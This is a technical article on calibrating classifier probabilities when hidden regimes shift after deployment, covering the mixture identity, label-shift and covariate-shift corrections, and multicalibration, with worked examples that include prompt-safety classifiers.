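# Calibrating classifier probabilities under distribution shift when errors depend on hidden regimes

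## What calibration is and how hidden regimes break it

A probabilistic classifier assigns each case a number between 0 and 1, the estimated chance that the case belongs to some class, such as patients with diabetes, loans that will default, or prompts to a language model that ask for something unsafe. A hospital refers patients whose risk exceeds some level, and a company running a chatbot blocks prompts that score above a threshold. These decisions make sense only if the probabilities are reliable, which usually means that 80% of the cases given a probability of 0.8 turn out positive. Statisticians call this agreement between stated probability and observed frequency calibration.

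Calibration is easy to measure and, in ordinary conditions, easy to repair. Problems arise when the data come from several regimes. The relation between score and outcome is stable within each regime but differs between them. Often the regimes are hidden, meaning that no label or recorded variable identifies them. A classifier can be calibrated on average over such data but miscalibrated in every regime. If the mix of regimes then changes after deployment, the classifier becomes miscalibrated on average as well.

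### Measuring calibration and repairing it

Let S be the score that a classifier gives to a case, and let Y be 1 if the case turns out positive and 0 if it does not. The classifier is calibrated when

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every score s.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) states the calibration condition for classifiers with many classes, where S is the confidence in the predicted class and Y records whether that prediction was correct. The simpler version is enough for two classes.

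A classifier that gives every case the overall rate of positives is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish one case from another. Calibration also depends on the population as well as the classifier. Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, makes the general point that calibration is a property of the system that generates forecasts and outcomes together, so anyone who claims it has to specify which cases count and what stays fixed as they accumulate.

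The standard picture is the reliability diagram. One sorts the cases into bins by score, say ten bins of width 0.1, and plots the observed frequency of positives in each bin against the average score there. For a calibrated classifier the points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores run too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (fraction of cases in the bin) × |observed frequency in the bin − average score in the bin|,

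with the sum running over all bins. If 60% of cases sit in a bin with a gap of 0.05 and the other 40% in a bin with a gap of 0.10, the ECE is 0.07. A stricter relative, the maximum calibration error, keeps only the worst bin.

Classifiers' calibration before any repair has varied with the technology. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found that the neural networks of the day gave well-calibrated probabilities, while naive Bayes, which treats features as independent, pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1. In 2017, Guo and colleagues measured ECEs typically between 4 and 10% in much deeper, more accurate networks. However, *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on training networks to be calibrated, cites a 2021 comparison in which two newer architectures, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

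The usual repair is a recalibration map, a function fitted after training that turns the classifier's score into a better probability. Fitting one requires held-out labelled cases but does not change the classifier. Platt scaling takes the raw output z, before it is converted to the range from 0 to 1, and returns σ(az + b), where σ is the logistic function and a and b are the values that make the held-out labels most likely. Temperature scaling divides all the raw outputs by a single parameter T, and a T above 1 makes predictions less confident without changing which class ranks highest. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises, and fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. The pool adjacent violators algorithm, which Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007) discuss, finds this function by sorting the cases by score and merging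 neighbouring blocks wherever the higher-scoring block has the lower rate of positives.

These maps can work very well. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling alone to cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. But each map depends only on the score, and practitioners ordinarily fit one map to data from all regimes together. As Guo and colleagues state, this pooled map assumes that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution.

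### Kinds of shift

Deployment can violate that assumption in several ways, which researchers classify by what changes and what stays the same. In the table, x is the input, y is the outcome and u is the regime.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y given x) | A chatbot gains many users who ask about programming, but any given prompt is as likely to be unsafe as before. |
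| Label shift | p(y) | p(x given y) | Flu becomes more common in winter, and people with flu have the same symptoms as in summer. |
| Concept shift | p(y given x) | in the strict definition, p(x) | A company rewrites its content policy, so that prompts it used to allow now count as unsafe. |
| Latent shift | p(u) | p(x and y given u) | A hospital adopts a risk model built elsewhere; its patients are poorer on average, but within each income group nothing differs. |

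The names for these shifts vary between papers. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected published definitions of covariate shift and found one under which p(y given x) changes, although the term usually means that p(y given x) stays fixed. They call label shift "prior probability shift". Latent shift also has several names. Storkey (2009), in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, describes "source component shift", a change in the strength of the components that contribute to the data. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, use the term "latent subgroup shift", and their running example is a move between hospitals with different patients.

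The classification matters because nobody can adapt a classifier to a new population without assuming something about what that population shares with the old one, as *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) notes, following older theoretical work. Latent shift is a fairly broad assumption. It includes covariate shift, where the regime influences the outcome only through the input, and label shift, where the regime influences the input only through the outcome. Outside those cases, p(x) and p(y given x) generally change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set joint changes aside as rare and so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". Their judgement covered joint changes of every kind. Latent shift is much narrower because the distribution within each regime stays fixed, and any hope of correcting for it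 depends on that restriction.

### The mixture identity

Suppose the data come from two regimes, A and B, and fix a score s. Let w be A's regime share at that score, meaning the fraction of the cases scoring s that come from A. Let α be the rate of positives among the A cases at that score and β the rate among the B cases. Every case comes from one regime or the other, so the pooled rate m is the average of the two rates, weighted by share:

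m = wα + (1 − w)β.

With unlimited data, and enough flexibility to fit any curve, a pooled map outputs exactly m. Subtracting each regime's own rate gives the map's error there:

error in A: m − α = (1 − w)(β − α)

error in B: m − β = w(α − β).

At a given score, the pooled map's error in one regime is the other regime's share of cases times the gap between the two rates, so the regime with fewer cases gets the larger error. If B supplies 5% of the cases at some score, the map misses A's rate by 5% of the gap and B's rate by 95%.

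*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) proves this identity for a safety classifier, a model that labels prompts or responses safe or unsafe. The regimes in that proof are the classifier's two possible verdicts, which are not hidden, but the algebra holds whether or not the regime can be observed.

The two regimes' errors, weighted by each regime's share, always sum to zero, so the reliability diagram looks fine. Finer bins would not help, because the errors cancel among cases with identical scores. For the same reason, the maximum calibration error is no better a guide here than the average.

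The identity does not give the size of the gap. The gap at a score is zero exactly when the regime adds no information about the outcome once the score is known. If this holds at every score, a change in the mix of regimes does not harm calibration. Whether it holds for real classifiers is an empirical question. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study the broader problem of cases that share a score but differ in their true probabilities, and call the resulting loss of accuracy in the probabilities grouping loss. In their example, a calibrated cancer-risk classifier assigns 0.6 to patients in two subgroups, one where everybody has cancer and another where only 20% do. (Two subgroups of equal size would give the 0.6.) They found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, notably under distribution shift. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping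 Loss Perspective* (2024) extends the analysis to the confidence scores of large language models, where the calibration error can also be zero while some individual scores are too high and others too low.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) demonstrate this more cleanly in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* by building the cancellation into synthetic data. They generated 10,000 cases in three clusters and shifted the true log-odds of a positive, relative to the classifier's scores, by −1 in one cluster, 0 in another and +1 in the third. The classifier looked nearly calibrated in the overall reliability diagram, but separate diagrams for the clusters showed large systematic errors. They also examined real predictions from twelve language models on four benchmarks. Some pairings of model and benchmark had much the same bias throughout, while others had pronounced regions of overconfidence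 next to regions of underconfidence. The gap between overall and regional calibration therefore varies, and an overall ECE doesn't indicate its size.

### A worked example

Take the cases that score 0.8. Regime A supplies 62.5% of them, and 95% of those are positive. Regime B supplies the remaining 37.5%, of which 55% are positive. The pooled rate is

0.625 × 0.95 + 0.375 × 0.55 = 0.80,

so the pool is exactly calibrated at this score. Yet 0.8 is 15 points too low for every A case and 25 points too high for every B case, and B, the minority, has the larger error, as the identity requires. Averaged over all the cases regardless of direction, the stated probability is off by almost 19 points, with an ECE of zero.

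Now let A's share at this score fall to 20%. The true rate becomes

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.63,

while the map still outputs 0.8. Nothing inside either regime has changed: A cases at this score are still positive 95% of the time and B cases 55%. Even the map's errors within the regimes are what they were, 15 points too low and 25 too high. They have merely stopped cancelling. In general the pooled rate moves by the change in share times the gap, here −0.425 × 0.40 = −0.17, so a large change of mix does no damage where the gap is small, and a large gap does no new damage while the mix holds steady.

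Suppose someone then collects new labels and refits the map. At this score it now outputs 0.63, and the pool is calibrated again. But a new pooled map only redistributes the errors between regimes. The error for A, now the minority, has grown from 15 points to 32, while the error for B has shrunk from 25 to 8.

People who run a classifier may have some idea of the overall mix of regimes, but the identity uses each regime's share at a particular score. Bayes' rule connects the two. As long as nothing changes within each regime, a change in the overall mix multiplies the odds of A against B by the same factor at every score. In the example, those odds went from 5 to 3 down to 1 to 4, a factor of 0.15, which is what would happen if A's overall share fell from 50% to about 13%. At a score where A used to supply 90% of the cases, the same change would leave it with about 57%. The same change in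 the mix therefore moves the true rate by different amounts at different scores, even if the gap between the regimes is constant, so subtracting a fixed amount from every probability will not restore calibration.

### Regimes inside the input and regimes outside it

The choice of remedy depends heavily on whether someone looking at the cases could tell A from B, although the points made so far hold either way.

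Suppose regime A consists of English prompts and regime B of Portuguese prompts. The regimes are hidden in the sense that no label or recorded variable identifies them, but a careful reader could tell the language from the text. The chance that a particular prompt is unsafe does not depend on how many Portuguese prompts arrive that month, so at the level of the input, the change of mix is only covariate shift. The pooled map fails because the score omits information that the input contains. A function of the whole input could output 0.95 for the English prompts and 0.55 for the Portuguese ones and remain correct under any mix.

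Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, produced a failure of this type without any explicit regimes. They trained a deliberately imperfect classifier on synthetic data, calibrated it by isotonic regression, then shifted the input distribution while holding p(y given x) fixed. Among cases assigned probabilities between 0.7 and 0.8, between 70 and 80% were positive in the original population, but nearly all were positive in the new one.

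Imagine instead that A and B are two teams of reviewers who interpret a content policy differently. Prompts go to the teams at random, and the log does not show which team judged which prompt. Nothing in a prompt now reveals its regime. Every prompt scoring 0.8 has a 62.5% chance of coming from A, so 0.8 is the best available probability for each of those prompts individually and not merely for the lot of them. After the change in shares, the best available probability for each is 0.63. The function p(y given x) has itself changed, since

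p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, u) p(u | x), summing over the regimes u,

and p(u | x) moves with the regime shares. No fixed function of the input is right both before and after, however much data went into it. To an observer who does not know about the two teams, the whole episode would be hard to distinguish from concept shift.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues calculate the error from carrying the old p(y | x) into the new population. It is the sum over regimes of p(y | x, u) times the change in p(u | x), and more data from the old population does not reduce it. They add that this error is non-zero whenever the inputs and the regime shares both shift, which seems too strong in general. If the input determines the regime, as when the regime is the language of a prompt, then p(u | x) is 0 or 1 in both populations, so its change and the error are both zero. The error is also zero if the outcome does not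 depend on the regime once the input is known. Their claim does hold in the case they consider, where patients with similar records have different outcomes because their social circumstances differ.

The same distinction limits what a diagnosis can find. For squared error, grouping loss is the variance of p(y | x) among cases with the same score. If all the English prompts at 0.8 have a true probability of 0.95 and all the Portuguese ones 0.55, that variance is 0.625 × 0.375 × 0.40², or about 0.04. In the two-team example it is zero, because p(y | x) equals 0.8 for every prompt. No region of the inputs is miscalibrated before the shift, so no search of the original data would find one.

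Finding regimes of this second sort requires information from outside the input. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues rely in part on a proxy, an additional variable that carries noisy information about the regime, such as a patient's region as an indication of income. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) covers the case where two hidden conditions produce the same distribution of the proxy, so the proxy can't separate them. One can then recover at most the classes of conditions that the proxy distinguishes.

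Most real regimes presumably lie between the two examples. The wording of a prompt may make one regime more likely without determining which one applies. A richer function of the input would then remove part of the error, but the rest would still be vulnerable to the next change in the mix of regimes.

### Five views on what to do

Pampari and Ermon argue for keeping a single recalibration map and correcting it for the shift by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Multicalibration, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues credit to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in 2018, requires calibration at once on every group in a specified and possibly very large collection. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar doubt that anyone can specify the relevant groups beforehand, and try to discover the regimes from the pattern of the classifier's errors. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues model the regimes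 as hidden components of a mixture, and reweight the components when their shares change. Others, including Sandoval and Topcu, expect a correction to become inaccurate eventually, and would monitor the deployed classifier and refit on fresh labels when monitoring detects a problem.

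## Keeping one recalibration map and correcting it for the shift

When a classifier is first used on a new population, few or no labelled cases are usually available. The best argument for keeping the old recalibration map is that most of what the old labels showed still holds under some shifts. Under label shift, the proportions of positives and negatives change, but the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Knowing the new proportions is then enough to correct every probability the classifier gives. Because the correction is applied to the classifier's outputs, it works even on a model available only through an API.

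The argument depends on knowing the kind of shift. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) consider label shift a reasonable assumption in medicine, where diseases cause symptoms and a pandemic changes how many people are ill.

### The label-shift correction

Let π be the prevalence, meaning the fraction of positives, in the old population, and π′ the prevalence in the new one. In the old population, Bayes' rule gives the odds of a positive at score s as

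P(Y = 1 | s) / P(Y = 0 | s) = [p(s | Y = 1) / p(s | Y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)].

Label shift changes only the last factor. Writing the same equation for the new population, dividing it by the old one and taking logarithms gives

logit(p′) = logit(p) + logit(π′) − logit(π),

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), p is the old calibrated probability and p′ the new one. The whole correction is one constant, which moves the log-odds of every case by the same amount.

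Suppose prevalence rises from 20% to 35%. The overall odds of a positive go from 0.25 to about 0.54, a factor of 2.15, so the constant is log 2.15, or 0.77. A stated probability of 0.50, or even odds, becomes odds of 2.15 to 1, a probability of 0.68. Likewise, 0.10 becomes 0.19 and 0.90 becomes 0.95. The ranking of cases stays the same, but the right threshold changes. A company that wants to block all prompts with at least an even chance of being unsafe should now block those with an old score of 0.32 or higher.

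The formula requires p to be calibrated in the old population, so the recalibration map comes first and the correction second. Sun, Song and Hero (2023) show in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* that, under label shift, the best map for the new population is the best map for the old population followed by the correction.

### Finding the new prevalence without labels

Averaging the classifier's probabilities over the new cases gives an estimate of the new prevalence that is biased towards the old one. Ziegler and Czyż (2019), in *Unsupervised Recalibration*, prove that for a calibrated two-class classifier this average moves in the same direction as the prevalence, but by less.

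Consider a classifier with only two scores, which flags 70% of positives and 5% of negatives. At a prevalence of 20%, it flags 18% of cases, and 78% of flagged cases and 7% of unflagged cases are positive. Suppose the classifier reports these proportions as its probabilities. When prevalence rises to 35%, it flags 27.75% of cases, but its average stated probability is 26.9%, well below the new prevalence.

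One remedy inverts the confusion matrix, the table of how often the classifier flags each class. The fraction flagged must equal 0.70π′ + 0.05(1 − π′), so

π′ = (0.2775 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.35.

This works even if the stated probabilities are wrong, because it uses only the two error rates. But the division magnifies sampling error. Here an error of one percentage point in the fraction flagged becomes 1.5 points in the prevalence, and it would become 10 points for a classifier that flags 30% of positives and 20% of negatives. Ziegler and Czyż found direct inversion of limited use in practice for this reason. They instead look for the prevalence that best fits the observed distribution of scores, with a penalty for differing greatly from the old one.

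The other standard remedy is expectation-maximisation (EM), which Saerens and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2002. It starts from the old prevalence and averages the probabilities over the new cases. It then uses that average as the new prevalence, corrects the probabilities by the formula above, and repeats these steps. In the example, the successive estimates are 26.9%, 30.7%, 32.8% and 33.9%, converging on 35%.

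EM needs calibrated probabilities to start from, and small errors in them can make its estimate badly wrong. Suppose nothing has shifted and prevalence is still 20%, but the classifier assigns 0.15 to the unflagged cases instead of the correct 0.07. The average probability is then 26%. The first update raises every probability to match, which raises the average further, and the estimate eventually settles at 55%. A newer estimator, in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), still assumes label shift, as every estimator of this kind must.

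### Weighting old cases for covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the old labels are still right for their inputs, but the inputs occur in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects this by giving each old case the weight q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the densities of the inputs in the old and new populations, and fitting the recalibration map to the weighted cases.

Among prompts that score 0.8, 95% of the English ones and 55% of the Portuguese ones are unsafe. If English falls from 50% of all prompts to 13%, each old English prompt gets a weight of 0.26 and each Portuguese one 1.74. The weighted rate of unsafe prompts at that score is 0.63, which matches the true new rate without requiring labels for any new prompts. Weighting makes the estimate less precise. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 old prompts at that score now carry about as much information as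 565 unweighted ones. No weight exists for inputs that occur in the new population but never occurred in the old one.

For text or images nobody knows p and q, so the weights have to be estimated. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction under Dataset Shift*, describes how CPCS, a calibration method from 2020, does this by training a second classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. If that classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability d of being new, the input's weight is d/(1 − d). The correction then depends on how well this second classifier is calibrated, and estimated weights have failed in tests on safety classifiers.

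### How well the corrections work

A small labelled sample from the new population can replace the prevalence estimators. Sun and colleagues fit the map on plentiful old labels and use the new labels only to estimate how common each class is. They judge the result by its risk, the mean squared distance from the best probability obtainable from the score. Given enough old data, the number of new labels needed to reach a risk of ε grows as 1/ε, compared with ε^(−3/2) for a map fitted from scratch on new labels. Cutting the risk tenfold therefore takes ten times as many new labels instead of about 32 times.

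In their simulation, prevalence fell from 50% to 10%, with 1,000 old labels and 100 new ones. The combined method had a risk of 0.0034, compared with 0.019 for the old map without correction and 0.051 for a map fitted on the 100 new labels alone. That last map was fairly well calibrated, but it did badly because 100 labels support only a handful of bins, so it gave the same probability to very different cases. A hundred labels still leave some uncertainty about prevalence, though. If the true value is 35%, the standard error is almost 5 percentage points, and in the earlier example the corrected value for an original probability of 0.50 could easily be anywhere between 0.63 and 0.73.

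*LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024) estimates the calibration error in the new population using labels only from the old one. For each bin of scores, it takes the fraction of old cases that were both positive and in the bin, multiplies it by π′/π, and divides by the fraction of new cases in the bin. Under label shift, the result is the rate of positives among new cases in the bin. In the two-score example, this gives 0.14 × 1.75 / 0.2775, or 0.88, for the flagged cases, the same as the log-odds formula. LaSCal then picks the temperature that minimizes the estimated error.

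Popordanoska and colleagues tested it on photographs, wildlife-camera images and Amazon reviews, with classes of unequal size in the old population and equal size in the new one. It matched or beat every other method they tested, including EM after a recalibration step. It did much better than the others on CIFAR-100, where about half the classes had fewer than 30 examples from the old population.

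LaSCal does less well in Moreo's comparison, which covers more methods. The paper also proves that three problems are equivalent: calibrating a classifier on an unlabelled population, estimating the prevalence there, and predicting the classifier's accuracy there. A perfect solution to any one gives a solution to the other two. For example, the average of perfectly calibrated probabilities is the prevalence, and a perfect estimate of the prevalence among cases with the same score is their calibrated probability.

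For label shift, Moreo tested 16 methods on ten tabular datasets with four types of classifier, drawing test samples with prevalences from 0 to 100%. EM after a recalibration step had the best average rank, 5.48. Plain EM had 5.71, LaSCal 7.11 and ordinary Platt scaling 9.75. LaSCal may have done worse partly because all these problems had two classes. It divides the log-odds by a temperature, which leaves a probability of 0.50 unchanged, whereas the exact correction has to move it.

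Some bad failures don't show up in the averages. With logistic regression on a dataset with 2.1% positives, EM cut the root-mean-square gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies from 37 points under Platt scaling to 10. But with naive Bayes on a yeast dataset, the gap was 34 points under Platt scaling and 59 under EM, and recalibrating before EM did not help. Naive Bayes is notoriously miscalibrated, so one would expect EM to fail there.

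To test calibration under covariate shift, Moreo trained language-model classifiers on reviews from one website and gradually mixed in reviews from another. No method designed for covariate shift had a better average rank than Platt scaling, which ignores the shift. Several did beat it consistently when the source was Yelp and the topics differed most. In the parallel experiments on estimating prevalence, the best methods under one kind of shift were among the worst under the other. Moreo concludes that users should be fairly sure which kind they face, which is a lot to require for a method whose appeal is that it needs no new labels.

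In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested the correction on typed decision models, a newer type of system that returns probabilities over a set of user-defined options without generating text. These models have no training data for the task, so they have no old prevalence to start from. Iqbal and colleagues instead use the model's average prediction on unlabelled development data, which they call the implicit prior. This also protects against the runaway estimate in the example above, because EM starting from the average of 26% would leave unshifted probabilities unchanged.

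One study resampled five datasets to 50 different class mixes and applied EM to Jev, a commercial model. The ECE fell by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two tasks where Jev was worst calibrated, and didn't change significantly on the other three. Starting EM from the true class frequencies instead of the implicit prior made calibration worse. On financial sentiment, the ECE was 0.172 with the true frequencies, 0.089 with the implicit prior, and 0.107 with no correction.

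On hate speech, EM alone reduced the ECE under shift from 0.271 to 0.254, while recalibrating on labelled development data and then applying EM reduced it to 0.071. Most of the error was present before any shift, so most of the improvement came from fitting a good map. Averages over many shifts can hide large errors under individual shifts. At a confidence threshold meant to accept 80% of cases, one simulated shift raised Jev's error rate on accepted hate-speech cases by 22 points. Iqbal and colleagues also call their results an optimistic case for prior correction, since resampling guarantees that only the class frequencies change.

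### Correcting each recorded subpopulation

The same correction can serve several regimes if a recorded variable identifies the regime of each case. Ziegler and Czyż propose estimating the prevalence in each subpopulation from unlabelled scores, then shifting the log-odds by a different constant in each. Their penalty keeps the estimates for small subpopulations near the old prevalence, because these groups have too little data to justify a larger change. This is about the simplest correction that treats regimes differently, and it can use a variable that the classifier never used, without retraining the classifier.

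The first test of the method covered a whole population, using a general image classifier to distinguish beetles from butterflies in shrunken photographs. The classifier was calibrated for equal numbers of each, then applied to a collection with 11% beetles. Its average probability of a beetle was 23 to 27%, depending on image size, while the method's estimate of the beetle share was at most 17%. Accuracy on the smallest images rose from 82.6% to 89.3%. Calling everything a butterfly would have scored 89%, so the gain mostly shows how bad the uncorrected probabilities were. The method also took its error rates from full-size pictures, so its central assumption held only roughly.

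They then split a balanced collection of pictures into two groups with different proportions of beetles. Correcting each group separately never hurt, and it helped most when the proportions were very unequal. But they assigned the pictures to groups at random within each class, so the groups differed only in class frequency.

Ziegler and Czyż advise against using the method when the classifier already responds to features that indicate the subpopulation, because a second adjustment can exaggerate the difference. They also advise against correcting university admission tests by parental income, which would favour richer applicants over poorer ones with the same score. *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration* (Nguyen et al., 2024) extends prevalence adjustment to several confounding features whose correlation with the outcome varies between sites, again using unlabelled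 samples from each new site.

### When regimes differ in more than class frequency

In the two-regime example, where the true rate at a score of 0.8 is 95% in A and 55% in B, how well these corrections work depends on why the rates differ. Suppose they differ only because positives are more common in A, at 87% of cases against 30% in B. A change in the mix of such regimes is label shift, even if nobody has identified them, so the log-odds formula applies. When A's share of all cases falls from 50% to 13%, overall prevalence falls from 59% to 38%, and the formula turns 0.80 into 0.63, exactly the true rate at that score in the new mix. If the regimes are on record, correcting each one separately gives 0.95 in A and 0.55 in B.

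Suppose instead that 40% of cases are positive in both regimes, but the classifier misses two thirds of the positives in B and only 5% of those in A. A classifier trained mainly on English might miss positives this way when prompts are in Portuguese. The classifier gives only two scores, 0.80 and 0.21, and 40% of A cases and 24% of B cases get the higher one. The scores are calibrated on the pooled cases before the shift, and A's share again falls from 50% to 13%.

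| Stated probability | True rate in A | True rate in B | Pooled rate after the shift | Probability after prevalence correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Prevalence has not changed, so a correction using its exact value would do nothing and leave both errors in place. Using an estimate makes calibration worse. Because fewer cases now score 0.80, both EM and the inverted confusion matrix estimate prevalence at 29% instead of 40%, and the correction lowers every probability. This reduces the error at the higher score but increases it at the lower one, where the true rate has risen. The ECE goes from about 12 points without correction to 15 with it.

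Importance weighting does better here if the regime is visible in the input. Weighting the old prompts by language gives the correct pooled rates of 0.63 and 0.32, though the errors within each language remain. Weighting cannot correct for a shift between the two teams of reviewers, because the prompts do not change when one team takes over more of the work. Every weight therefore equals 1, and every estimate of prevalence from unlabelled data stays the same. There is a general proof that both corrections err under latent shift.

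Recording the language would not fix the prevalence correction either. Applied to the Portuguese prompts alone, the correction would estimate a prevalence of 25% from the low number of high scores, when the true prevalence is 40%. It would then reduce the lower probability from 0.21 to 0.12, although the true rate among the Portuguese prompts given that probability is 0.35. A modest sample of labelled Portuguese prompts would reveal the error and could be used to fit the right probabilities for that language directly.

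## Requiring calibration on every group that can be named

Labelling some Portuguese prompts solves the problem only if somebody has thought to check Portuguese. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes specifying a very large collection of groups and requiring the classifier to be calibrated on all of them, so that nobody has to pick the right one. If the collection is rich enough, one of its groups may closely resemble a regime that nobody has identified, and the classifier will then be nearly calibrated in that regime too.

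Their main example is a bank that lends to a community where most people are unlikely to repay. The bank could give everyone there the community's average chance of repaying. These predictions are perfectly calibrated on the community as a whole, but the members who would repay never get a loan. Requiring calibration on those members as well would prevent this, if the bank's data can identify them.

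### The definition

A group is a set of cases picked out by a known function of their features, such as "Portuguese prompts under 50 words". A classifier f is multicalibrated on a collection of groups if, for every group G in the collection and every probability v that f assigns,

|P(Y = 1 | f(x) = v, x in G) − v| ≤ α,

where α is a tolerance such as 0.05. The original definition exempts a fraction α of each group, because nobody can check a score that hardly any cases receive. In practice the scores go into bins, and the condition applies to each cell, meaning the cases from one group in one bin.

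The collection cannot include every possible set, because one of those sets contains exactly the cases that turn out positive, and only a perfect classifier is calibrated on it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore restrict the collection to sets that a simple computation can pick out, such as combinations of four attributes or the branches of a small decision tree. When an auditor later finds a group that did better than its predictions, the classifier was at fault if a simple rule could have identified the group beforehand. Otherwise, the difference may be due to chance.

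### Which hidden regimes are covered

Calibration on a group approximately carries over to a regime if the two contain nearly the same cases. Among cases that the classifier assigns a particular probability, suppose a fraction ε of those in the regime lie outside the group, and a fraction δ of those in the group lie outside the regime. The rates of positives in the two sets then differ by at most ε + δ, so if the classifier is calibrated on the group to within α at that probability, it is calibrated in the regime to within α + ε + δ.

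In the running example, 95% of the English prompts scoring 0.8 are unsafe, compared with 55% of the Portuguese ones. Suppose the collection has no group for Portuguese but has one for prompts containing "ã" or "ç", which includes 90% of the Portuguese prompts and none of the English. Multicalibration gives the prompts in that group a probability of 0.55. The rest, almost all of them English, get 0.93. If the Portuguese prompts outside the group are unsafe as often as those inside it, their probability is 38 points too high. But they are only a tenth of the Portuguese prompts, so the average error for Portuguese falls from 25 points to just under 4.

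Multicalibration doesn't help with the two teams of reviewers, because every group definable from the text contains the teams in the same proportions. Probabilities can be calibrated on every such group and still be wrong for both teams. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the guarantee may mean little if the recorded attributes can't identify the people who matter.

### Finding gaps and correcting them

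The algorithm can start from an existing classifier or from a probability of 0.5 for everybody. It goes through the cells, comparing the average stated probability in each with the rate of positives among its labelled cases. Whenever the gap exceeds the tolerance, it shifts every probability in the cell by the size of the gap, setting any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. It skips cells that hold very few of their group's cases, and stops when a complete pass makes no corrections.

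One pass is usually not enough, because groups overlap. Lowering the predictions for Portuguese prompts from 0.80 to 0.55 changes the average prediction for chemistry prompts, some of which are in Portuguese. It also moves the Portuguese prompts into a different bin, where they may make a previously calibrated cell miscalibrated.

The corrections cannot go on undoing each other forever, because each one reduces the squared error. Let p be the true probability of a case and q its stated probability, and let d be the average of p − q in the cell. Adding d to every q reduces the cell's average squared error by

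avg[(p − q)²] − avg[(p − q − d)²] = 2d × avg(p − q) − d² = d².

If the cell holds a fraction m of all cases, the overall squared error falls by m × d². Suppose the algorithm corrects only cells that hold at least 0.5% of cases and have a gap of at least 0.05. Each correction lowers the squared error by at least 0.0000125. If every prediction starts at 0.5, the initial squared error is at most 0.25, so the algorithm can make at most 20,000 corrections.

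Among the prompts scoring 0.8, correcting the Portuguese ones reduces the mean squared error by 0.375 × 0.25², or 0.023, and correcting the English ones reduces it by 0.625 × 0.15², or 0.014. The total is the grouping loss at that score. Multicalibration is therefore compatible with accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any classifier can be multicalibrated with almost no increase in squared error, and that the squared error falls if the probabilities change a lot.

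In practice, the gap must be estimated from labels. If the estimate is off by e, the reduction in squared error is m × (d² − e²), so a correction increases squared error whenever the estimation error is larger than the gap.

### The cost in labels

At a true rate of 0.8, the standard error of the observed rate from n labels is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), which is 0.02 when n is 400. Twenty disjoint groups with ten score bins each make 200 cells, so this precision in every cell requires 80,000 labels.

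That figure assumes an equal number of labels in each cell. If a group makes up 1% of the traffic and a tenth of the group falls in some bin, random sampling would need 400,000 labels to get 400 in that cell. Sampling by cell requires far fewer labels, and it is possible because each case's group and score are known before it is labeled.

Overlapping groups need fewer labels than disjoint ones, since each label counts towards every group that contains the case. If 20 yes-or-no attributes each split the data in half, and the scores spread evenly over ten bins, 8,000 labels are enough to put 400 in each bin of every group defined by one attribute. If the attributes are also independent, 16,000 labels are enough to do the same for all 760 groups defined by pairs of attributes.

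However, those 760 groups have 7,600 cells, and about 350 of those cells would show a gap above 0.04 by chance even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated. Guarding against these false alarms takes more labels per cell, but the number of labels that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' method requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

A tighter tolerance α requires more labels. Their bound is proportional to 1/α^5.5, so halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, put the requirement at roughly 1/α⁴ for standard algorithms of this type and 1/α³ for the best possible method. At the latter rate, halving the tolerance takes eight times as many labels, as one would expect if there are twice as many score bins and each cell needs four times as many labels.

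### Whether ordinary training already does it

The squared-error argument also gives a reason to doubt that the extra step is necessary. Closing a gap in any cell reduces error, so a flexible classifier trained to minimise error should already have closed most gaps. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon cite a proof that perfect training makes neural networks multicalibrated on the groups that some smaller network can compute, though the proof does not establish how small that network is.

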